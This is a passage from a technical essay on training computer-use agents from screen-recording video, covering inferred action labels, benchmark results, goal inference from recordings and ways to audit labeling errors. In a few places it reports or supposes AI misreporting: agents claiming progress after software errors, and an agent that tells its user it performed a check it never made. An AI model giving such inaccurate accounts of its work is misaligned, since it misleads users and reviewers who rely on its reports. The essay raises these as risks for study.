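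Some problems with screen recordings would remain even if the actions were recorded rather than inferred. At the moment of a click, the cursor is already on the button, so a policy can learn to click wherever the cursor is. When the agent works by itself, the cursor is wherever the agent last left it. This is another case of the brake light problem. To address it, Xie and colleagues search backward for a screenshot in which the cursor is away from the target. They also discard videos in which the presenter has drawn boxes or arrows around the buttons.

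They describe another error that occurs when the target isn't visible in the chosen screenshot. A model asked to locate the close button may output a position in the top corner because close buttons are usually there. The policy then learns to click on a button it can't see. Their system checks whether the target is present and discards positions it can't verify.

### What the labels did for agents

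The usual test for these agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, which was released in a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Lu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on actions they had inferred from video and then on human demonstrations. In 2025 it completed 15.8% of the tasks, compared with 9.3% for the same model trained only on the demonstrations. When trained with half the video, it completed 13.3%. The video stage also included a small set of screenshots with labeled buttons, so the video may not account for all of the improvement.

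Song and colleagues ran a comparison that says more about label quality. They labeled the same videos in two ways, with their own model and with TongUI, an earlier method that asks an existing computer-use agent to infer the actions. These are the success rates from 2025:

| Model and test | No video | TongUI labels | *Watch and Learn* labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
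| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The last two columns use the same videos, so the differences between them come from the labels. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which could already use a computer, training with the TongUI labels gave worse results than using no video. Those labels came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so the model was training on its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

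Some of these differences could be due to chance. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) also gives 27.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, averaged over two runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The gain from the better labels was only 3.8 points. But the differences on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of tasks for Windows, are in the same direction.

Standard Intelligence reports no OSWorld score. In its own tests, agents trained on inferred actions were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating interfaces than agents trained on the contractors' data. They improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to noise in the labels. The two datasets probably contained different footage, and the company cut the contractor runs short because the data had begun to repeat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the typing result is consistent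 with those of the other two systems, whose labels were less accurate for typing than for clicks.

The company's only comparison with a model that had not trained on internet video is a driving test. With less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy in choosing between left, right and no key, well above the other model.

Lu and colleagues also ran a second benchmark, AgentNetBench, which checks individual steps against human demonstrations. Training on video raised overall accuracy from 64.1% to 69.3%, but lowered accuracy at declaring a task finished from 59% to 24%. These last two figures are rough because the benchmark has only 100 tasks. The drop is probably because the inferred actions don't include one for declaring a task finished, since a person who has finished just stops. A log of mouse and keyboard signals wouldn't include one either, so training on recorded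 actions instead wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. An agent that fails to stop when a task is done could, for example, place the same order twice.

All of these scores are far below those of current agents. In August 2026, Yutori listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified and an agent that could also run code at 90.2%. Steel.dev's list, checked in October, had a top score of 86.1%. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI, and the best agent listed by Steel.dev fully completes 32.0% of them.

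Inferred actions may help stronger agents less. Training on the labels from *Watch and Learn* added 11.1 points for the weakest model in the table and 3.8 for the stronger one. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.6 points, from 43.9% to 45.5%, when it received labeled videos as examples in its instructions instead of training on them. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, attributed the success of the leading models in July 2025 mainly to large amounts of human demonstration data.

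### Why a wrong send matters more than a wrong scroll

If an agent scrolls too far, the next screenshot shows the mistake and the agent can scroll back. If it sends an unfinished email, seeing the mistake doesn't help much. To compare the two, let $n_k$ be how often the agent performs action $k$, $e_k$ its error rate and $c_k$ the cost of one error. The expected cost is

$$\sum_k n_k\, e_k\, c_k$$

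Suppose an agent scrolls 500 times and sends five emails a day, and gets 4% of each kind of action wrong. If a wrong scroll wastes one second and a wrong email takes an hour to sort out, scrolling errors waste an average of 20 seconds a day and email errors waste 720. Eliminating every scrolling error would raise the agent's accuracy from 96% to 99.96% but reduce the time lost by less than 3%.

It also matters whether the labeling model misses an action or infers one that didn't happen. Suppose a presenter sends an email with the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+Enter and the labeling model misses it. The agent learns to write emails without sending them, which is annoying but easy to notice. If the presenter instead saves a draft and closes the window, and the labeling model infers that she sent it, the agent learns to send drafts that people still wanted to read over. Each mistake counts as one wrong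 label, so both lower measured accuracy by the same amount.

Many mail programs also have separate keys for archiving and deleting a message, and as with Enter and Escape in the permission dialog, pressing either one looks almost the same on screen. If the labeling model consistently labels archiving as deleting, the agent will delete messages that people meant to keep. *VideoAgentTrek*'s figures suggest that such keypresses are among the hardest actions to label.

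Lu and colleagues, Song and colleagues and Standard Intelligence do not report accuracy separately for sending, deleting, buying or giving consent. The first two sort actions by gesture, so a click on "Next" and a click on "Delete account" both count as clicks. Accuracy on the clicks that matter most could therefore be much lower than the 95% that *Watch and Learn* reports for all clicks. Its reference data probably contains few of these clicks, because the program skipped pages that required a login, and people usually have to log in before they can send, delete or buy anything.

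Developers should be able to measure label accuracy separately for controls such as "Send", "Delete", "Buy" and "Accept". Xie and colleagues require each label to identify the control by the text on it, such as "Export". A developer with labels like these could pull out every label that names one of those controls and check it against the video, although this would miss actions taken with keyboard shortcuts.

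An agent trained on perfect labels could still learn to be careless, because presenters often demonstrate on things that don't matter. They delete a sample folder, email themselves or buy something with a test card. They can click through a warning without reading it because they know nothing is at stake. An agent that imitates them accurately may also click through the warning when deleting a user's only copy of a folder.

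### What recorded actions cost

The main alternative is to pay people to do tasks while software logs their actions. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) reports that 634 annotators spent six months collecting about 22,000 tasks for OpenCUA. Song and colleagues put OpenCUA's cost at more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task. In AgentTrek, an agent follows written tutorials and a model checks the results. This produced about 10,400 trajectories for $5,727, or 55 cents each.

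For *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), staff recorded about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications at 30 frames per second, with every click, drag, scroll and key press logged to the millisecond. The recordings total only 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task. A team of around 70 people spent an average of 60 to 90 minutes on each task, or 10,000 to 15,000 hours in all. The researchers paid by the hour and don't give a total, but at $10 an hour the work would cost $100,000 to $150,000. Those hours probably include drawing boxes around every visible button and menu in selected screenshots, so recording alone would cost less.

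Agents trained on recorded actions still make many mistakes. Nayak and colleagues had people check 576 actions proposed by OpenCUA-32B, an agent trained on OpenCUA's recorded demonstrations. It chose the right kind of action 86% of the time, but when the action needed a screen position, it chose the right one only 52% of the time. In one drawing program, it aimed for a panel on the far right instead of a tool on the left. So when an agent trained on inferred actions clicks the wrong button, errors in the inferred labels may not be the cause.

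Developers could use inferred actions for scrolling and ordinary clicks, and pay annotators to record the actions that are hard to undo. At OpenCUA's price, 10,000 tasks that end in sending, deleting, buying or giving consent would cost about $14,500. But annotators would probably do these tasks with test accounts and someone else's money, so they would have little reason to hesitate before clicking "Buy" or to read what they were agreeing to.

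## Guessing the goal behind a recording

A log of clicks and key presses doesn't show what the person was trying to do. To follow instructions, an agent needs examples that pair an instruction with the actions that carry it out, but most internet video has at most a title and some narration to indicate the goal. Developers therefore often use another model to generate an instruction, a reason for each step, or both from the recording. Mistakes in this generated text are goal errors, and can occur even when every action label is right.

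### Reasons written after the fact

For VideoAgentTrek, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a "thought" for each inferred action. They gave it the action, screenshots from before and after, and a transcript of the presenter's speech from a minute before the action to a minute after. They instructed it to write four to eight sentences in the first person about what "I" aim to accomplish and why now. It was to treat speech as a weak hint, trust the screenshots if the two conflicted, and avoid hedging.

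These rules favor confident reasons over true ones. If a presenter mutters "no, not that one", the speech is the best evidence of what they wanted, yet the prompt gives it less weight than the picture. GPT-5 also had to explain actions that never happened. If a consent notice disappears by itself and the labeling model infers a click on "Accept", GPT-5 has to give a reason for accepting. And because GPT-5 saw the result of each action, it could write expectations that always came true, whereas the agent has to write its thoughts before it knows the result.

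To see how this text becomes a training target, write $r_t$ for the thought at step $t$, $a_t$ for the inferred action and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ for the frames so far. Leaving out the earlier thoughts and actions, which the policy also sees, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \big[\log \pi(r_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) + \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, r_t)\big]$$

The first term trains the agent to write the thought that GPT-5 wrote, and the second trains it to take the inferred action after writing that thought. Neither term measures whether the thought matches the presenter's actual reason, which nobody recorded.

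In *Watch and Learn*, Song and colleagues used such text more sparingly. They fine-tuned their agents on screens and actions alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote reasons only for the labeled videos that other models received as examples in their instructions, with each video's title serving as the task description. These are the success rates on OSWorld:

| Model | No examples | Frames only | Frames and actions | Frames, actions and reasons |
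|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 18.4% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 45.5% |

Adding the reasons helped at least as much as adding the actions, so developers have a good incentive to write reasons. But the comparison doesn't show that these were the presenters' own reasons, since a plausible invented reason for opening a menu could help an agent just as much.

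Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each tutorial into tasks, write an instruction and a short plan for each task, and give a reason for each of the user's actions in a sentence or two. They trained their published agent on the instructions but not the reasons, so it learned to choose an action given the screen, its previous steps and an instruction that GPT-5.5 had inferred. A wrong instruction in such data can change how the agent interprets a user's request. If the reasons are included in training, a wrong one changes how the agent explains itself and may also change which action it takes.

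### How often people and models recover the goal

*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this kind of inference works. The researchers took recordings of people doing known tasks on websites and Android phones, hid the tasks, and asked other people and two models to work them out from the screenshots and recorded actions. A description matched the true task only if completing either one would also complete the other. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" was only a partial match for "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh".

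| Who described the goal | Matches, websites | Matches, Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

The model scores are from 2024 and probably well out of date. The human scores are more informative, although they come from only two people describing 50 recordings of each kind. Both people saw the true actions and still missed the exact goal in a fifth to a quarter of cases. On Android they agreed 94% of the time, so they often gave the same wrong answer. A developer who checks goal descriptions by seeing whether two annotators agree could easily miss these errors.

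Many of the Android mismatches arose because the goal was already met. If the task was to turn on Wi-Fi but it was already on, the recording showed someone opening the Wi-Fi settings and changing nothing, and the annotators wrote "Show WiFi settings".

In a web example, a user had to book a "12-inch wheel truck". Only one truck on the list matched, and it was also the cheapest. Both annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. Either goal leads to the same clicks, so the annotators had to rely on their assumptions about what people usually want. The permission dialog had the same ambiguity between Enter and Escape, but in the truck example the recording shows every action.

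Whether such a mistake does harm depends on how a developer uses the description. "Book the cheapest truck", paired with a booking of the cheapest truck, is a good example of following an instruction. The same pair is misleading if the developer uses it to teach the agent what this customer cares about, because next time the cheapest truck may be the wrong size.

Other mistakes make the training example wrong. Between 12% and 22% of the models' descriptions named a task that was not completed in the recording. The models often confused whether a setting ended up on or off. People did not make this mistake when the goal was clear. If a recording of someone turning off location history is labeled "Turn on location history", it teaches an agent to do the opposite of what its user asks.

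Two rules in the study's prompts would be risky if a developer reused them to write training instructions. One rule told the models to ignore pop-ups and default dialogs, such as requests to accept cookies. A recording in which someone accepts tracking and reads an article would then be labeled "read the article", and the agent would learn that reading includes accepting tracking. The other told the automatic scorer to treat "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable. That is reasonable when comparing descriptions of a shopping trip, but for an agent, adding an item to a cart is a very different action from paying for it.

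Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, tried to get similar results from models small enough to run on a phone. In their method, one model first summarizes each step, using the steps immediately before and after it as context. Another model then reads only the summaries and writes the goal. The summaries kept including guesses about the user's intentions, so the researchers gave the first model a separate field for "speculative intent" and discarded its contents.

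The scoring splits each goal into facts, such as a flight's destination and date. Precision is the share of the model's facts that are in the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal's facts that the model found. F1 combines the two. On the web recordings, the two-stage method raised Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75, slightly above the 0.73 of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

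Fine-tuning at first taught the second model to make up details, because the true goals in its training data often contained details that were missing from the summaries. When Cohen and colleagues removed those details from the training goals, precision rose from 0.76 to 0.81, while recall fell from 0.77 to 0.75. Even then, 4 of the 20 outputs they checked by hand included made-up details, such as a selection the user never made, and omissions were more common.

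Any labeling model trained to produce complete goals from incomplete evidence could learn to add details the recording doesn't support. Removing those details makes a description more faithful to the recording, but not always to what the person was trying to do. Cohen and colleagues mention a user who was asked to delete all emails from a certain sender when there were none. The recording shows only a search, so a description limited to the evidence would leave out the goal of deleting emails.

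### Accidents and failed attempts

Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that the person in every recording had achieved their goal, and for their manual scoring they discarded recordings where this was not true. People in internet videos may not achieve their goals. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied messier behavior, using 120 recordings of 54 novices who thought aloud while doing open-ended work in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The researchers used the speech to establish what each person was trying to do, with Gemini 2.5 Pro drafting the answers and people checking them. The models being tested were given only 32 frames of each clip, without sound.

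Given four possible goals, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the right one 71% of the time. It recognized which of nine states a person was in, such as exploring, debugging or being frustrated, only 45% of the time. The models' most common mistake was to take frustration or debugging for purposeful action or exploration. Claude recognized only 9% of the moments when someone needed help.

Newer models may do better, and a labeler with the presenter's audio has evidence these models lacked. Tutorial presenters have usually rehearsed, so they get stuck less often than novices. But the errors are worrying for anyone turning recordings into training data, because a model that mistakes struggling for progress will write sensible reasons for clicks the person made because they were lost.

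Physical accidents pose a similar problem. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2020) collected over 20,000 clips from compilations of people's mishaps, and annotators marked when each action stopped going as intended. The paper's models were much worse than people at identifying that moment. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) used the same videos to test general-purpose models, for instance by hiding the middle of a clip and asking what had happened. The models performed up to 32% worse than people.

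People start to recognize the goal behind a failed attempt very early in life. In 1995, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had adults try and fail to do simple things with toys in front of 18-month-olds. For example, an adult would pull at the ends of a small dumbbell and let a hand slip off before it came apart. When the children were given the toys, they completed the intended acts about as often as children who had watched the adult succeed. Children who had only seen the adult handle the toys rarely did. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same slipping movements, and far fewer children pulled the dumbbell apart. The children apparently used what they knew about people as well as the movement itself.

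Some developers of AI agents change the goal of a recorded run to fit its outcome. *AgentHER* (2026) prompts a model to write a new user request for an agent's failed run, one that makes the run "a PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution". A second model rejects requests that the run doesn't fully satisfy. *AgentBrew* (2026) also rewrites the instruction, and it deletes the agent's original reasoning because the agent may have reported progress where the software returned an error. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites the instructions for robots' failed runs, after a model discards runs that contain only accidental motion.

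For Meltzoff's adult, this approach would produce the instruction "slide your hand off the end of the dumbbell". The failed run then becomes a correct example of how to bring about an outcome, which makes it useful. These three methods also start from an agent's run, so the developer has the original instruction and knowingly replaces it. A model labeling human video can make the same replacement without anyone noticing, and the new instruction is then taken to be what the person wanted.

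### One wrong menu

Suppose a spreadsheet user wants the headings to stay visible while she scrolls. She opens the Data menu, looks at it for two seconds, presses Escape, opens the View menu and clicks "Freeze top row". Every action label is correct. A labeler could describe her goal in several ways:

| Description | What it implies about the Data menu | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Freeze the top row" | It was a detour | To freeze a row, sometimes open the Data menu first |
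| "Open and close the Data menu, then freeze the top row" | She wanted every step | To follow a list of steps that no user would ask for |
| "Check the data tools, then freeze the top row" | She wanted to look at it | That opening and closing the menu counts as a check |
| "Keep the headings visible" | It was a detour | What freezing a row is for |

The last description is closest to her purpose but also the hardest to infer. Someone who freezes the top row might instead be preparing the sheet for a colleague or demonstrating the feature.

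Xie and colleagues prompt GPT-5.5 to count "brief detours" as part of the current task, but also to include only "task-relevant actions". If a presenter opens the wrong menu during "Freeze the top row", GPT-5.5 could reasonably keep that detour or leave it out. If it keeps such detours and 30% of presenters make the same mistake, the agent learns to open the wrong menu 30% of the time. Leaving them out gives the agent a cleaner demonstration but no example of backing out of a wrong menu.

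Lu and colleagues think long videos teach agents to persist after failures and correct errors, which may make such videos valuable for training. Their video-trained agent scored 14.1% on OSWorld with a limit of 20 steps and 15.8% with a limit of 50, while the agent without video training gained nothing from the extra steps. This is weak evidence, because the 50-step figures come from one run each.

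A model that must give a reason for every step in a recording can present a person's mistake as a deliberate choice. If the person opens the wrong menu and closes it, a model with instructions like those given to GPT-5 might write "I open the Data menu to make sure no filter is active" and then "Everything looks fine, so I close it". An agent trained on this may later open the wrong menu and tell its user that it was checking for filters, so someone reviewing its work would read about a check the agent never made.

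The choice of description matters more when the detour has consequences. Suppose she opens the Share panel instead and, while backing out, accidentally sets the sheet to "anyone with the link". If the labeler writes "Freeze the top row", the agent gets an example in which freezing a row involves making the sheet public. The description "Make the sheet public and freeze the top row" misstates what she wanted, but it is much safer because the agent learns to publish a sheet when a user asks for that. An accurate description of her goal is dangerous here unless the labeler also removes or marks the accident.

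### Why the behavior alone can't settle it

A longer recording of the same user might make her goal easier to guess. If she always opens the Data menu before freezing a row, she probably has a reason, whereas doing it once was probably a slip. But even a complete record of what she would do in every possible situation would not determine what she wants.

Ng and Russell (2000) showed part of the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which asks what reward a person must be pursuing if they act optimally. Let $\pi(s)$ be what the person does in situation $s$. For a candidate reward $R$, let $Q_R(s, a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and behaving like the person afterward. The person is optimal under $R$ if

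$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, b) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } b$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides are always zero, so the condition holds for any behavior. Every recording is therefore consistent with a person who wants nothing, and many other rewards usually fit too. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by preferring rewards that are small and that make departing from the person's behavior much worse than following it. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers, not the behavior.

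The wrong menu raises a further difficulty, because the user was not acting optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) considered this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's biases and slips. The observed behavior tells us only that $p(R) = \pi$. At least three absurd pairs always satisfy this:

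- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is for doing exactly what they did. Our user wanted to open the Data menu and close it again.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always doing what they want least, and the reward is the opposite. She desperately wanted to avoid that menu.
- The person ignores rewards and acts by reflex. She wanted nothing.

One might hope to rule these out by preferring simple explanations. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the behavior from them, so for some fixed constant $c$, every pair that fits satisfies

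$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c$$

Each absurd pair needs only a description of the behavior plus a few fixed lines of code, so its length is at most $K(\pi) + c$, where $c$ is a constant large enough for both bounds. No explanation, including the true one, can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true one is probably more complex, since it must also identify which parts of the behavior were mistakes. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, and that we can't get these from observation alone.

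Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the paper does not establish that the true explanation is more complex. He argued that similar reasoning would stop us from separating the laws of physics from the conditions they act on, which physicists seem able to do. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) took a more practical approach. They tried to learn people's biases from tasks where the reward is already known, then use those biases to interpret behavior elsewhere. Their method still needs outside information, which it gets from the known tasks.

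In practice, labelers bring many assumptions, as Meltzoff's toddlers and the annotators who recovered four out of five goals did. Language models have learned similar assumptions from human writing, so their descriptions can still have value despite the theorem. But the theorem does mean that someone has to choose the assumptions, and some current choices are poor for internet video, such as assuming that every recording shows a successful attempt or that every action had a purpose.

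Recorded actions would solve a small part of this problem. A log would keep a labeler from inventing reasons for clicks that never happened, and it would reveal keyboard shortcuts, such as those for saving or copying, that hardly change the screen. It would not show whether opening the Data menu was a mistake, or why someone booked a truck that was both the cheapest and the right kind. An accidental click appears in the log as an ordinary click, and a person who finds the Wi-Fi already on leaves no action to record. The studies by Berkovitch and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues both used recorded actions, so none of the mistakes in them came from inferring actions from video.

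## How labeling errors can be detected

If an agent deletes a message that its user wanted to keep, the labels it learned from may have been wrong. The agent may instead have learned the wrong goal from correct labels, or lacked information that the people in the videos had. Checking the labels can reveal only the first of these problems, and to find a wrong goal, someone usually has to watch what the agent does.

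| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it misses | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording some of the video makers | Any wrong action, including those caused by different habits | Wrong goals | Recruiting people, protecting their privacy | Proposal |
| Replaying inferred actions | Actions that would have looked different | Actions with the same visible result | A copy of the environment | Yes, for robots and driving |
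| Comparing several labeling models | Random errors, unfamiliar footage | Mistakes the models share | Extra training | In a related robot method |
| Training on recorded and inferred actions from the same video | Label errors that change behavior | Problems that recorded actions also cause | Recorded demonstrations, two or more agents | Yes, for success rates in a robot simulation |
| Testing the agent where two goals diverge | Wrong goals, whatever caused them | Goals nobody thought to test | Designing the situations | On a small scale in Minecraft |

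### Counting the errors that matter

Suppose a model labels a million actions correctly except for 1,000 deletions, all of which it labels "archive". Checking 3,000 labels at random wouldn't help much, because only about three would be for deletions. The auditor would find about three errors and correctly report 99.9% accuracy, even though the model mislabels every deletion.

The solution is to check deletions separately. If the model mislabels a fraction $e$ of them, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

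$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen deletions and finds no labeling errors, that is evidence that the error rate for deletions is below about 0.1%. With 300 checks and no errors, the upper limit is about 1%. If one action in 1,000 is a deletion, the auditor would need about three million actions to find 3,000 deletions.

To find mislabeled deletions, an auditor has to select deletions by what people did, not by what the labeling model inferred. Suppose the videos contain 1,000 deletions, and the model labels 200 of them correctly and the other 800 as "archive". An audit of the "delete" labels would find no errors, because all 200 are correct. The errors are among the "archive" labels, and if archiving and deleting look the same on screen, a reviewer can't find them from the video alone and needs a log of the key presses.

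The number of people who made the deletions also matters. If 30 people made all 3,000, and whether the model misreads a deletion depends on the person's mail program, the audit has in effect tested only 30 cases. It then supports only the much weaker conclusion that the model fails for fewer than about 10% of people.

With a limited budget, most checks should go to the actions where errors do the most harm. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best split for estimating the total cost of errors, if every check costs the same. The number of checks for each kind of action $k$ should be proportional to

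$$n_k\, c_k \sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)}$$

where $n_k$ is how often the action occurs, $c_k$ is the cost of an error and $e_k$ is a rough guess at the error rate. Take the agent that scrolls 500 times and sends five emails a day, where a wrong scroll wastes a second and a wrong email an hour. If the error rates are equal, 97% of the checks should go to emails. Random sampling would give them 1%. Audits should therefore be stratified by consequence, meaning that the auditor groups actions by how much harm an error could do, then checks each group and reports its error rate separately.

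### Recording the people who make the videos

The best evidence about labels for internet video would be a log of what the video makers pressed. In the permission dialog example, the people in the reference data accept 90% of requests and the video makers accept 20%. Twenty logged dialogs from the video makers would contain about four acceptances instead of the 18 expected from the reference data, which is a large enough difference to reveal the problem.

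For the systems described so far, this is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues measured accuracy on their freelancers' play, and the reviewers of VideoAgentTrek's labels could check them only against the videos. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which describes an agent for many 3D games, comes closer, because its developers paid annotators to play and were also exploring whether to record consenting users of their product. Choi and colleagues have already released suitable software, which logs the screen, sound, keyboard and mouse at 60 frames per second without noticeably slowing an ordinary gaming computer.

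Paying 50 video makers for ten hours each would cost $10,000 at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its freelancers, though people with a large audience would probably want more. The people who agree may be more careful than those who refuse. A log of every key they press would also include any passwords they type. Nobody can go back and record the actions in old videos.

Rare actions are expensive to collect from ordinary play. If a player does something once every ten hours, 3,000 examples take 30,000 hours and cost $600,000. Asking people to do it once a minute would take 50 hours and cost $1,000. Developers can use these staged recordings to check whether deleting and archiving look different in the frames, but not to estimate how often the video makers choose each one, because the developer told the people being recorded which to do.

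Some players display their controllers on screen, which makes an easier but partial test possible. A developer could hide the display from an inverse dynamics model, have the model infer the button presses from the rest of the picture, and compare its inferences with the display. This would measure accuracy on real internet video, but only for games played with a gamepad and for the kind of player who displays one.

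### Replaying the inferred actions

Replay can detect labeling errors by carrying out the inferred actions from a clip's starting situation and comparing the result with the video. If the person went right but the inferred action is "left", the two soon differ. Replay requires no recorded actions, but it needs an environment that can start from the same situation. This is easy to arrange for a robot in a simulator but usually impossible for a stranger's computer desktop.

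In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) filter generated robot videos by replaying the inferred commands on a simulated robot. They use a small network to check whether the simulated and generated videos show the same motion. They trained this network on recordings of real robots. Each recording was paired with a replay of its own commands as a match, and with replays from a different moment or a different recording as mismatches, so nobody had to find examples of bad labels by hand.

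To test the filter, the researchers inspected 400 samples and found 27 in which the video was fine but the inferred commands didn't match it. Replay rejected 19 of the 27. A model that checked only whether the video looked physically possible rejected one, as expected, since the errors were in the commands.

Filtering also raised the robots' average success rate on 24 simulated tasks from 22.7% to 29.3% when each task had 300 demonstrations. A preliminary check of the videos accounted for 1.5 percentage points of this gain and replay for the other 5.1. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, filtering added only 0.6 points, so accurate labels for generated video seem to matter less when a developer has plenty of real recordings.

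The network still makes many mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested it on 500 new pairs, 100 of them mismatched. Their results imply that a setting strict enough to reject a quarter of the matched pairs would still accept about 42 of the mismatched ones. The simulated scene for the humanoid used in these tasks also contains no objects, so the filter can check how the robot moved but not whether it would have picked anything up.

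*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes driving agents trained partly on actions inferred from logs of real traffic. When the researchers replayed the exact inferred actions, the simulated cars stayed within a millimeter of their logged paths on average. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of options introduced a sideways error of about 10 centimeters. To stop such errors from accumulating, the researchers moved each car to its logged position after every step. Resets like these let a developer test each label separately. Without them, one late turn can make all the later labels look wrong.

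The actions in this simulator are themselves small changes in position, so a match to within a millimeter shows that the cars moved correctly, but not whether a driver slowed down by braking or by easing off the accelerator.

Replay cannot detect a wrong label if the inferred action produces the same frames as the actual one. In the permission dialog example, if the labeling model always infers "accept", every label passes replay, although 80% of them are wrong.

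Developers could use replay to find actions that can't be identified from video. They could start two copies of a program from the same moment, press Enter in one and Escape in the other, and compare the screens and the saved settings. If the screens match but the settings differ, video of that screen can't show which key was pressed, and developers need recordings that include the keypresses. Standard Intelligence has the equipment for this test. It can copy the memory of a running virtual computer and start many identical copies from it, and its 80,000 virtual computers complete more than a million test runs an hour. The company describes using them to test agents, so using them to check labels is a proposal.

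Where no simulator exists, a forward model can predict what each action would have done, but it has to learn from recorded actions rather than the inferred labels. If a labeling model swaps "left" and "right" throughout, a forward model trained on its labels learns that "left" moves the player to the right, so every swapped label passes the check.

A forward model gives limited assurance that inferred actions are correct, even when training also uses some real actions. In *Sample-Efficient Unsupervised Policy Cloning from Ensemble Self-Supervised Labeled Videos*, Liu, Chen and Li (2024) trained a labeling model for Procgen's arcade-style games using the agent's own logged actions and a forward model, which predicted the next frame's features from the labeling model's internal code. On new expert play, the labeling model inferred only 50.4% of actions correctly in Starpilot and 33.1% in Miner.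 The forward model's input didn't include the final button, so it couldn't catch a good code that was translated into the wrong button.

Some labeling errors may be harmless, because several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in some games. The agent trained on the Miner labels scored 9.3, while one trained with the 2018 method of Torabi and colleagues, which produced correct labels only 10.4% of the time, scored 5.8.

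The least demanding checks don't require replaying the inferred actions. Wang and colleagues describe two that other researchers built for generated robot video. TACO checks whether a robot's joints could carry out the inferred commands, and EVA rewards a video generator for videos whose inferred commands are smooth and within the robot's speed limits. Such checks can catch impossible movements, but they miss errors that are physically feasible, such as a smooth movement toward the wrong cup.

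### Why labeling models can agree on the same mistake

Developers can also train several labeling models and distrust the labels on which they disagree. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from human corrections. Versions of the policy saved at later stages of training propose actions for uncorrected moments in older runs, and the method accepts a proposal only if the versions roughly agree. If they disagree at one step, it also rejects the rest of that short sequence, even if they agree again later. The method relabels a robot's own runs instead of human video, but the same rule could filter the output of several labeling models.

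Agreement between models is strong evidence that a label is correct only if the models make their mistakes independently. Five models that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong on one label in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they have all learned the same mistakes.

Models trained on the same reference data are likely to share mistakes. In the permission dialog example, they all learn the same habits, whatever their size or random starting point, so they all infer "accept" and are wrong in 80% of the videos.

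A labeling model's confidence has the same weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, the labels to which it assigns 90% probability are right 90% of the time. The model in the dialog example is perfectly calibrated on the reference data, but on the videos the labels it gives 90% are right only 20% of the time. Discarding every label below 85% would leave all of these wrong labels in place, while discarding every label below 95% would remove them along with every example of how anyone responded to the dialog.

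Confidence can still help decide which actions to infer first, as in Standard Intelligence's labeling model. But to find labels that depend on people's habits, a developer would do better to change the assumed habits and see which labels change. By the formula for an ideal labeling model,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} \propto p(s' \mid s, a)$$

So the developer can divide each probability by how often people in the reference data take that action in that situation, which a policy cloned from the same data can estimate. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the labels that the model would produce if every action were equally common:

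| What the video shows | Inferred action | Probability with reference habits | Probability with equal habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chest lid opens | Right mouse button | About 100% | About 100% |
| The dialog closes | Accept | 90% | 50% |
| The dialog closes with a flicker | Accept | 64% | 17% |

The video frames are enough to determine the label for the chest but not for the dialog. This proposed check would need no new recordings. It can identify which labels depend on the video makers' habits, but not what those habits are.

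### Do errors gather in unusual situations?

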